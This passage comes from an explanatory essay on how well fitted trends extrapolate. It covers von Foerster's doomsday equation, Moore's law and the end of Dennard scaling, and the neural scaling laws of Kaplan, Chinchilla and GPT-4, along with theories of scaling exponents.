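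His replacement formula is much harder to believe. It replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline that mirrors the earlier rise. With growth of a little under 1% a year after 2023, population would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The formula also predicts 5.82 billion people in 2062. The population would have to shrink by an average of 75 million people a year from 2030. Only about 60 million people now die each year, so births would have to nearly stop or deaths rise enormously. The United Nations expects a peak above 10 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's curve fits the last three centuries well, but there are no data from after the peak, and he got the decline from the symmetry of his equation.

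### A forecast or a warning?

In October 2026, *Science* published a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall on the paper. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes him calling the failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". This agrees with Yakovenko's finding that the hyperbola is specific to the industrial era.

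In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster, and recalls that he meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way to show that humanity should act on population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha thinks the paper was also about how past data fail to predict systems that can adapt.

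There is good evidence from 1960 that readers were not meant to take the predicted infinite population literally. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe in it and was using the equation to get attention. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level. But von Foerster also defended the paper vigorously against its critics, and MacEachern, who has read his correspondence, still finds his intention hard to determine. Von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter that *Science* planned to print, then had to revise his answer hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

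Rocha is probably right about the purpose, but this defends the formula less well than he suggests. A warning of this kind still depends on a prediction that growth will keep accelerating unless someone sets out to control it. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed to predict doomsday to within about ten years and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. Neither remark seems intended to show the limits of induction.

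Population growth slowed, and people's own decisions were a major reason. Some governments limited family size, China's most of all, but birth rates also fell in countries that never did. People can change a pattern in their own behavior by responding to it, although it would be hard to show that many couples had fewer children because of an equation in *Science*. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that holding the population steady would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, but death rates have fallen too, and the population is still growing.

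## Why did Moore's law last, and in what sense has it ended?

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, depends on people's decisions, as the doomsday formula does. The difference is that chip makers worked to stay on their curve once they knew about it. The name "Moore's law" covers several trends, one of which stopped about twenty years ago while others continue more slowly.

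### Moore's five points

An integrated circuit is a complete electronic circuit on one piece of silicon. Most of its components are transistors, which act as tiny switches. Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of these circuits. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he asked how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin the whole circuit. The cost per component therefore falls at first and then rises as components are added. In 1965 it was lowest at 50 components per circuit.

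The number of components per circuit that minimized the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, for circuits developed between 1959 and 1964. He extended it to 1975 and forecast 65,000 components, about what sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 would give.

Moore had no theory that required a doubling every year, but he did check whether anything known would prevent it, much as one might look at the gaps between a spring's coils to see how much further it can compress. Factories were already precise enough to fit a transistor into a square two thousandths of an inch wide, so 65,000 components would need only a quarter of a square inch. The number of components could therefore grow more than a thousandfold, as he forecast, without the components getting smaller.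 He also argued that heat would not be a problem, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component.

Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, judges that Moore's 1965 forecast proved quite accurate. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down into its causes. By the yearly doubling law, complexity had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

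Moore expected the first two trends to continue, but he thought cleverness could add no more than another factor of four, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already left little space unused. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. His figures roughly support this forecast, since a 640-fold increase in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

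Moore revised his fitted curve well because he changed the slope before the data showed a slowdown and could name the factor that was running out. He got the timing wrong because charge-coupled memories were too sensitive to natural background radiation and failed. As Mollick explains, the slowdown then came almost at once, so chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast, although his new doubling time was right.

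The historical record behind the law was also less regular than it looked. Moore's 1975 graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find any from those years close to the possible limit. Leaving them out makes sense if the line marks the most complex chip that was economical to make, but then chips below the line could not count against the law. Moore's business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without this qualification, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last when the industry changed.

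### Count, density, cost and speed

People use the name for at least four quantities:

- **Transistor count** is the number of transistors on a chip. It can rise simply because the chip gets bigger.
- **Density** is the number of transistors per square millimetre.
- **Cost per transistor** falls only if density rises faster than the cost of making each square millimetre.
- **Speed** can mean the clock frequency, which is how many steps a processor takes per second, or the amount of work it completes.

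A processor's speed and its number of transistors can change separately. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which carried out 20 million instructions per second in 1989. A 1991 version carried out 41 million with the same number of transistors.

Moore's original version was about cost. Intel's *Press Kit* combines transistor count and cost, with the number of transistors doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In a popular version, performance doubles every 18 months, though none of the writers Mollick asked could trace that number to its source. When he fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, he found that density doubled about every 26 months. Over a decade, doubling every year gives a factor of 1,024, doubling every 18 months gives about 100, and doubling every 26 months gives about 25.

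### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, in a paper reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). A transistor uses roughly CV² of energy each time it switches, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the electric charge the transistor has to move per volt. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, both C and V fall, so each switch uses less energy.

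1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.
2. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, because the transistor's area halves while its insulating layer gets 1.4 times thinner. V² falls by a factor of 2, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of 2.8.
3. Each transistor can switch 1.4 times as often.
4. The power used per unit of area changes by a factor of 2 × 1.4 / 2.8, which is 1.

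The chip does more work without getting hotter, but this depends on lowering the voltage, as the next table shows. Each column gives the change over one generation of chips.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
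| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor is supposed to conduct only when the voltage on its control electrode, the gate, is above a threshold, but some electrons have enough thermal energy to get through even when it is off. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, explain that this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on kT/q. Here kT is the thermal energy that appeared in the law of specific heats, and q is the electron's charge. Making the transistor smaller does not change kT/q. In one of their examples, lowering the threshold by about 160 millivolts increases leakage a hundredfold, so halving a threshold of 320 millivolts would have about that effect.

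Once engineers could no longer lower the threshold voltage, lowering the supply voltage to save energy made transistors slower. The supply voltage had fallen in step with transistor size since the mid-1990s, but it hardly fell after the 130-nanometre generation. Current was also leaking through the insulating layer under the gate. In a 2006 IBM report, Dennard and his colleagues wrote that this layer could not get any thinner without a successful new material. According to Shape of Code's *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026), the leak became serious when the layer was less than seven atoms thick, and chip makers redesigned it in 2007 with materials such as hafnium oxide. The new materials improved the insulation but could not change kT/q, which still limited how far the threshold voltage could fall.

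Shape of Code dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007, though Horowitz and colleagues already described the slowdown in 2005. By then, chips could tolerate little additional heat. Designers had been doubling the clock frequency with each generation, faster than Dennard's rules allowed, and power per unit area had risen thirtyfold since the mid-1980s.

Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the additional ones to add processing units instead of making each unit faster. Two units running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed with less energy, because slower circuits can use a lower voltage. The gain depends on the task, since some calculations are hard to split into parts that run at the same time.

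Dennard pointed out in 1974 that not every voltage in a transistor could be scaled down. Nobody could have predicted this limit from a curve fitted to the clock speeds of the 1980s and 1990s, because the limit had not yet slowed them down.

### An engine, not a camera

The physics explains why shrinking transistors was worth doing, but not why the industry did it at such a steady pace. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody discusses this question. According to Mody, the writer Kevin Kelly thinks the pace is inherent in the materials and people can do little to change it. The historian David Brock thinks the law is more like an act of Congress, in that the industry's leading institutions agreed to uphold it because it was useful.

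Moore's law was useful as a shared target because making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. A change in one step requires changes in others, and companies have to plan them long before the new chips exist, while keeping secrets from one another. The shared target let each company prepare for the same date without knowing exactly what the others were doing. The industry eventually set targets for almost every part of the manufacturing process in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Even the heads of chip companies had little choice but to keep up, because they believed their competitors would.

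The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described economics as "an engine, not a camera", meaning that economists help to create the markets they describe. Mody says the same of Moore's law, which on this account helped to produce the data that later confirmed it.

The account explains the later decades much better than the early ones. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 revision. By 1975, chips had already followed the yearly doubling for over a decade, so the shared target cannot explain how the trend began.

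Mollick also shows that competition could hold firms to the pace of Moore's law whether or not they believed in it. Japanese firms entered the memory chip market in the late 1970s. American firms tried to use several new techniques at once in the next generation of chips, which stored 64 kilobits, and ran into delays. Earlier, such delays would have postponed the whole generation, but the Japanese firms used improved versions of older designs and got their chips to market almost two years before the Americans. By 1983 they controlled three quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Firms that fell behind lost sales to rivals whose costs had already dropped, and firms that tried to get too far ahead could run into delays and fall behind too.

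A shared target can help companies coordinate their work and attract money for it, but it can't overcome physical limits. Clock speeds stalled even though the same companies had strong commercial reasons to keep making processors faster.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured what it took to keep the curve straight. They found that doubling the density of chips now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the product of two terms:

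growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity per researcher falls to an eighteenth of its earlier level. At that productivity, a workforce of early-1970s size would need about 36 years for a doubling that used to take two.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier version that put the increase at 25-fold, objected to the word "harder". Chips had by then gone through about 25 doublings and were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. This is a reasonable objection to treating exponential growth as normal, but it doesn't change the evidence that the industry had to keep adding researchers to keep pace with Moore's law.

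A graph of density against time does not show the 18-fold increase in research effort behind the trend. The graph would have looked just as steady if the number of researchers had never changed, but the trend's prospects would have been very different. Another 18-fold increase would mean 324 times the original effort, and at some point an industry runs out of people or money. Neural scaling laws have an advantage because their horizontal axis shows an input that someone has to pay for, such as model size, data or compute. Graphs of AI capability against calendar time, like those of Moore's law, leave out the inputs.

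### Slowing, dead or alive?

Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, compared transistor counts from 1975 to 2025 with Moore's law, using a new database of processors built with colleagues at MIT. He concluded that the law is "definitely slowing". His graph shows the average transistor count of each year's central processors, whereas Moore plotted only the most complex chips, so it is better evidence about typical processors than about the limit of what factories can make.

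*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an analysis in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that transistor density is growing more slowly, Dennard scaling has ended, and the amount of computation per unit of energy is improving more slowly. Total computing power can still grow quickly because companies can buy more chips. Six of the largest data centre operators were on course to spend over $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

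Some people in the industry expect density to keep rising for at least another decade. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, describes the plans of imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the major chip makers. "0.3nm" is the name of a generation and not the width of any part, since 0.3 nanometres is only slightly more than the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. The roadmap relies on stacking transistors on top of one another, and its measure of progress is the size of small groups of transistors called cells. This approach may well deliver denser chips, but it continues the old habit of redefining the law when the technology changes. The roadmap is only a plan, so it is not yet evidence that the trend will last.

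People who call the law dead often mean something other than transistor density. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared it dead in 2022 because customers could no longer expect the same performance for half the price every year and a half. Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said in the same month that it was alive and well, but he was referring to the number of transistors. Both had commercial interests in the question, since Huang was defending the price of new graphics cards and Intel was trying to win back its lead in manufacturing. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore*, gives a physical reason for pessimism: engineers have reached the limits of silicon in the last decade or so.

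Moore's original claim about cost is the hardest to check, because manufacturers rarely publish what a transistor costs them. The claim about density still holds in a weaker form, since density keeps growing but takes longer to double. The claim that each generation brings a much faster clock without extra heat has been false since the mid-2000s.

Performance can still improve in other ways. Koomey points to better software and further shrinking of the switches themselves, and says these gains will require changes in how companies organise their work. The *MIT Technology Review* analysis puts the ultimate physical limit on computing speed about 35 powers of ten beyond current technology. That limit leaves a great deal of room for improvement in principle, but it is no guide to how quickly anyone can achieve it, or whether progress will follow a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

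## How well have neural scaling laws extrapolated?

Neural scaling laws are curves fitted to the error of AI models, and they have predicted the error of much larger models well. In the best-known case, the larger model used at least 10,000 times the compute of any model in the fit. The laws have been less reliable at predicting how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data, and least reliable at predicting what a model will be able to do.

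### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p were always 1, the loss would be 0. A loss of 2 means p is typically e⁻², or about 14%.

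Researchers relate the loss to three quantities. N is the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens of text the model trains on. C is the compute, and a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

because a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed budget, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as much text.

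### The first curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields the error followed a power law, but the measured exponents usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theorists had mostly derived −0.5 or −1. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data if the exponent is −0.5, 7 times as much if it is −0.35, and about 20,000 times as much if it is −0.07.

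Better model designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also expected the power law to break down with very little data, where a model does hardly better than guessing, and with enough data, where its error levels off.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When only one resource was in short supply, they found

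L ∝ N^(−0.076)

L ∝ D^(−0.095)

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

The compute law held over eight powers of ten, and the shape of the model (many thin layers or a few wide ones) hardly mattered. But the law's exponent is only 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by just 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory. They also knew that the curves had to level off, because text is never fully predictable and the loss therefore cannot approach zero as their formulas imply. Two of the formulas also contradict each other if they are extended far enough. If a lab followed the researchers' advice and added data slowly as its budget grew, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. The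 curves cross at about 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers expected their laws to fail by that point. The largest training runs came close to that amount of compute within two years.

### Chinchilla's formula

Two of those runs were at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models and fitted a formula with a floor:

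L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **E** is the loss floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the amount of text grows.

They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

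The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed budget. Replace D with C/6N, and look for the N at which the loss stops falling and starts to rise. At that point

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so the two extra losses have to shrink together. It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and that the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute.

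A floor changes what it costs to make progress. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give 0.178 as the compute exponent for the loss above the floor, so halving that part takes about 50 times the compute, not a million. Halving the whole loss becomes impossible once it is less than twice the floor. (Leaving the floor out can also make a fitted exponent less than half as large as it should be, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).)

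Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times the data, would do better for the same compute. They trained that model and called it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and beat Gopher in 51 of them.

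This was a demanding test because Gopher's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest used in the fixed-budget experiments behind the prediction, and because the prediction went against other labs' practice of putting most of their extra compute into bigger models. But it was only one large-scale comparison, and Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which may account for some of its lead.

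### Why the two rules disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that, as compute C increases, model size should grow as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. The Chinchilla experiments gave about C^0.5 for both. With 100 times the compute, a lab following the earlier rule would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times the data, instead of increasing both tenfold. The earlier rule influenced OpenAI's GPT-3, which trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Gopher, which trained on about one. Chinchilla trained on 20.

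Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the error to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. It normally falls towards the end of training, but the earlier experiments used the same schedule however much data a model was meant to use. Losses measured partway through a long run therefore came from models whose learning rate had not finished falling, which made training on less data look worse than it is.

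Later experiments point to other causes. Pearce and Song noticed that the two groups had counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. By Pearce and Song's estimate, embeddings make up less than 5% of a model with a billion other parameters, but half of one with ten million and more than 80% of one with a million. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's formula to small models and left the embeddings out of the count, the best model size seemed to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

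Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier rule on two datasets. They then counted the compute used by the model's last layer, changed the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. With these changes, their result agreed closely with Chinchilla's. Carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential to this agreement.

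These two explanations overlap, since the last layer is among the parts that the earlier count left out. Kaplan and colleagues sensibly left those parts out because the curves then looked cleaner, but the resulting fit extrapolated badly. Pearce and Song show that, with this count, the best model size among small models follows a bending curve on log-log axes, rather than the straight line of a power law. A straight line fitted to part of that curve has the wrong slope for large models.

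### The data exponent moves

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. It estimated the best division of compute in three ways, only one of which was fitting the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The table compares the two fits. Its last three rows come from putting each model's size and data into the formulas.

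| | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Loss of Gopher | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's loss above the floor | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The original authors confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. They had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by 13% for a typical dataset. The reported uncertainty range for one exponent was a warning sign because it was only 0.001 wide, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

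The practical advice still held, because the other two methods had already given a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the key results also hold under sizable changes to the parameter counts. The new fit implies that a lab could have matched Gopher's loss with less than half the compute.

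The two fits differ by only about 3% on Chinchilla's loss, but they place the floor at different levels, so their estimates of how much of that loss further scaling could remove differ by almost half. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size begin to fall below a straight line at their highest compute budgets, and warned that even their rule might recommend models that are too large.

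### The GPT-4 forecast

The most impressive forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a set of its own code that was not in the training data. The final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

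If Pearce and Song's exponent holds, using 10,000 times the compute cuts the loss above the floor to about a fifth, so the forecast covered a large change. However, OpenAI published a graph without stating the error, and kept the model's size and compute secret. It had also put much of the project's effort into training methods that behave the same way at every scale, a stable arrangement that Cartwright would call a nomological machine. The forecast is good evidence that a careful lab can extend its own curve, but weaker evidence about what happens when the methods change.

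*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar success in particle physics, for models trained on records of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times as much compute, and the formula predicted each model's loss to within 1%.

A 1% error in predicted loss matters more when most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. For a language model like Chinchilla, 1% of the loss is about an eighth of the part that scaling can still reduce. The losses that the new fit predicts for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1.3%, though Chinchilla was clearly the better model.

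*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, as long as experimenters tune the training rigorously, but it advises caution in extrapolating them.

### From loss to abilities

Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in a model's abilities, much as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it.

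OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, writing short computer programs, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It sorted most of the problems in a standard test into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method works only for problems that the small models can solve at least occasionally, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, and it could not have forecast an ability that the small models lacked entirely.

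Other abilities were harder to predict. On one task, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined results from two earlier projects and found that performance on most tasks followed no predictable curve. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and some stayed flat before jumping. A curve that held in one set-up could also disappear when researchers changed the training data or the text they used to measure loss. According to the paper, however, the two projects may share unknown biases, and better measurement may reveal more regularity.

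Some of the difficulty in extrapolating comes from how researchers score tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will answer about 11% of questions correctly. At 90% accuracy per token, it will answer about 35% correctly, and at 99%, about 90%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

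*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another problem with predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose that scaling up a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 8% to 25%. The model's loss on the right answer improves, but it now chooses the wrong one. To predict the score, a researcher has to predict how the probability of every option changes with scale.

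### Can anyone test the scaling hypothesis?

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims about scaling. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of compute. They consider it testable, because the loss could stop falling, but uninteresting, since people care about loss only because they think lowering it brings new abilities. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. It matters much more, but they argue that nobody can refute it as it stands, because it includes no prediction of which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model gains no new ability, proponents can still claim that an even larger one will.

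They also worry about measurement. In people, scores on different reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that the tests measure something real. Researchers have not shown that the same tests measure the same thing in a language model.

The weak hypothesis is harder to test than they suggest, because Chinchilla's formula predicts that the loss will flatten near the floor. Anyone free to adjust the floor afterwards can explain away almost any flattening, so the test is fair only when researchers commit to the curve in advance, as OpenAI did. The hypothesis is also more interesting than they suggest, because labs used enormous amounts of compute following the C^0.73 rule, and much of it went to models that were too large.

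The objection to the strong hypothesis is sound, but it depends partly on how the hypothesis is defined. If the hypothesis includes unpredictability, it makes no exact predictions. A believer in scaling could drop that part and say instead that a named ability will reach a stated score at a stated amount of compute. OpenAI's programming forecast was a claim of this kind, and the result for the easiest problems shows that it could fail. The worry about measurement is also weaker here, because writing a working program is the ability people want, not a stand-in for some hidden intelligence. But this reply gives up one sweeping hypothesis for many small ones, and the evidence on individual tasks suggests that many of them would be false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions in advance and scoring abilities in several ways.

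### Frontier models now

Developers now often depart from the 20-token rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. By the new fit, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but generating each token would take about half as much. Chinchilla's formula can describe such a model because it accepts any combination of N and D, whereas the simpler curve of loss against compute applies only when compute is split between them in the best way.

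Model designs have also changed. Many models now use only some of their parameters for each token, or store numbers less precisely to save energy. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the laws carry over to new designs because C is an abstract quantity. On this view, C is the work that a standard model would need, and a clever design supplies that work more efficiently. This usefully separates the law from the engineering, but if every gain from a new design counts as efficiency, a change that really altered the curve would be hard to recognise. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey by Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), concludes that the laws do not always generalise across designs. In some vision models, for instance, performance levels off at high compute.

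The largest gap is that Chinchilla's formula has no term for two things that can happen after a model has learned to predict text. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The other is that developers can use more compute when someone uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or try several answers.

A candidate law describes how success rates rise with repeated attempts. In their survey, Sengupta and colleagues describe a study that found that the logarithm of the share of problems solved shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of attempts. If a model solves 20% of problems in one attempt and the exponent is −0.5, it will solve about 85% within 100 attempts. This counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the gain is useful only when someone can tell which answer is right. Other work in the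 survey suggests that a small model given more compute when it is used can be more efficient than a large one.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is more limited. The studies in the survey mostly concern agents that play games. They found that performance grew less than proportionally with model size and experience, and that laws from simple games carried over poorly to chess and Go. The published curves therefore give outsiders little basis for forecasting how much reinforcement learning will improve frontier models, though they don't show that it works badly there.

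OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from its training on text, and that later training with human feedback hardly changed them. A forecast of loss therefore covered the stage of training that mattered most for those exams. If a model gets more of its ability from reinforcement learning and from compute at the time of use, an equally accurate forecast could leave out much of what the model can do.

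## Is there now an explanation of neural scaling laws?

Researchers have proposed several explanations of neural scaling laws, but none accounts for the exponents of language models in general. Two theories from 2026 make predictions precise enough to test. One calculates an exponent from the statistics of a model's training text. The other derives the exponents from the network's design and implies that the text hardly affects them. Each matches some real models, but their predictions of how steeply the loss falls with more data differ by about a factor of two.

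### Two earlier ideas

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the geometry of the data. Photographs of faces have millions of pixels, but most of the differences between them come from a much smaller number of features, such as the lighting and the angle of the head. The number of these features is the dimension of the data, d.

Suppose a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into N small regions of width s and fits a flat surface in each. Then N = s^(−d), so halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters. A flat surface misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows as the square of the miss. So

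L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

This worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks, where Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension themselves, but poorly for language. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's group had measured implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a language model. Allowing for a loss floor widens the gap, since Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.35 implies only about 11 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan pointed out that 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, which may be higher when the data has a simple structure that the network can exploit. The language results are therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't predict the exponent for language.

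*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traced exponents to the dimension of the data. In its image experiments, merging categories into broader ones did not change the data exponent, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the labels.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead supposed that a model learns separate skills, the most frequently used ones first, and that the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(a+1)). After the model has learned n skills, the skills it hasn't learned add a loss proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−a). If a model also needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, n grows only as D^(1/(a+1)), where D is the amount of training data, and the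 loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the size exponent. A size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the skills theory predicts size exponents accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work by building an artificial task out of 500 subtasks. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models was weaker. Most tokens became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at just one, and the researchers suggested that predicting each of these tokens depends on several skills. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*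 (2026) applies the idea to training on a limited amount of text, where repeating the text cannot teach skills that it is too small to include.

### A prediction from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two measurable properties of a body of text. The main idea is that more training data lets a model use words from further back in the text.

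1. Earlier words help to predict the next one. The lowest loss that any predictor could reach with only the previous n tokens falls towards a floor as n grows, and its distance from the floor shrinks as n^(−γ).
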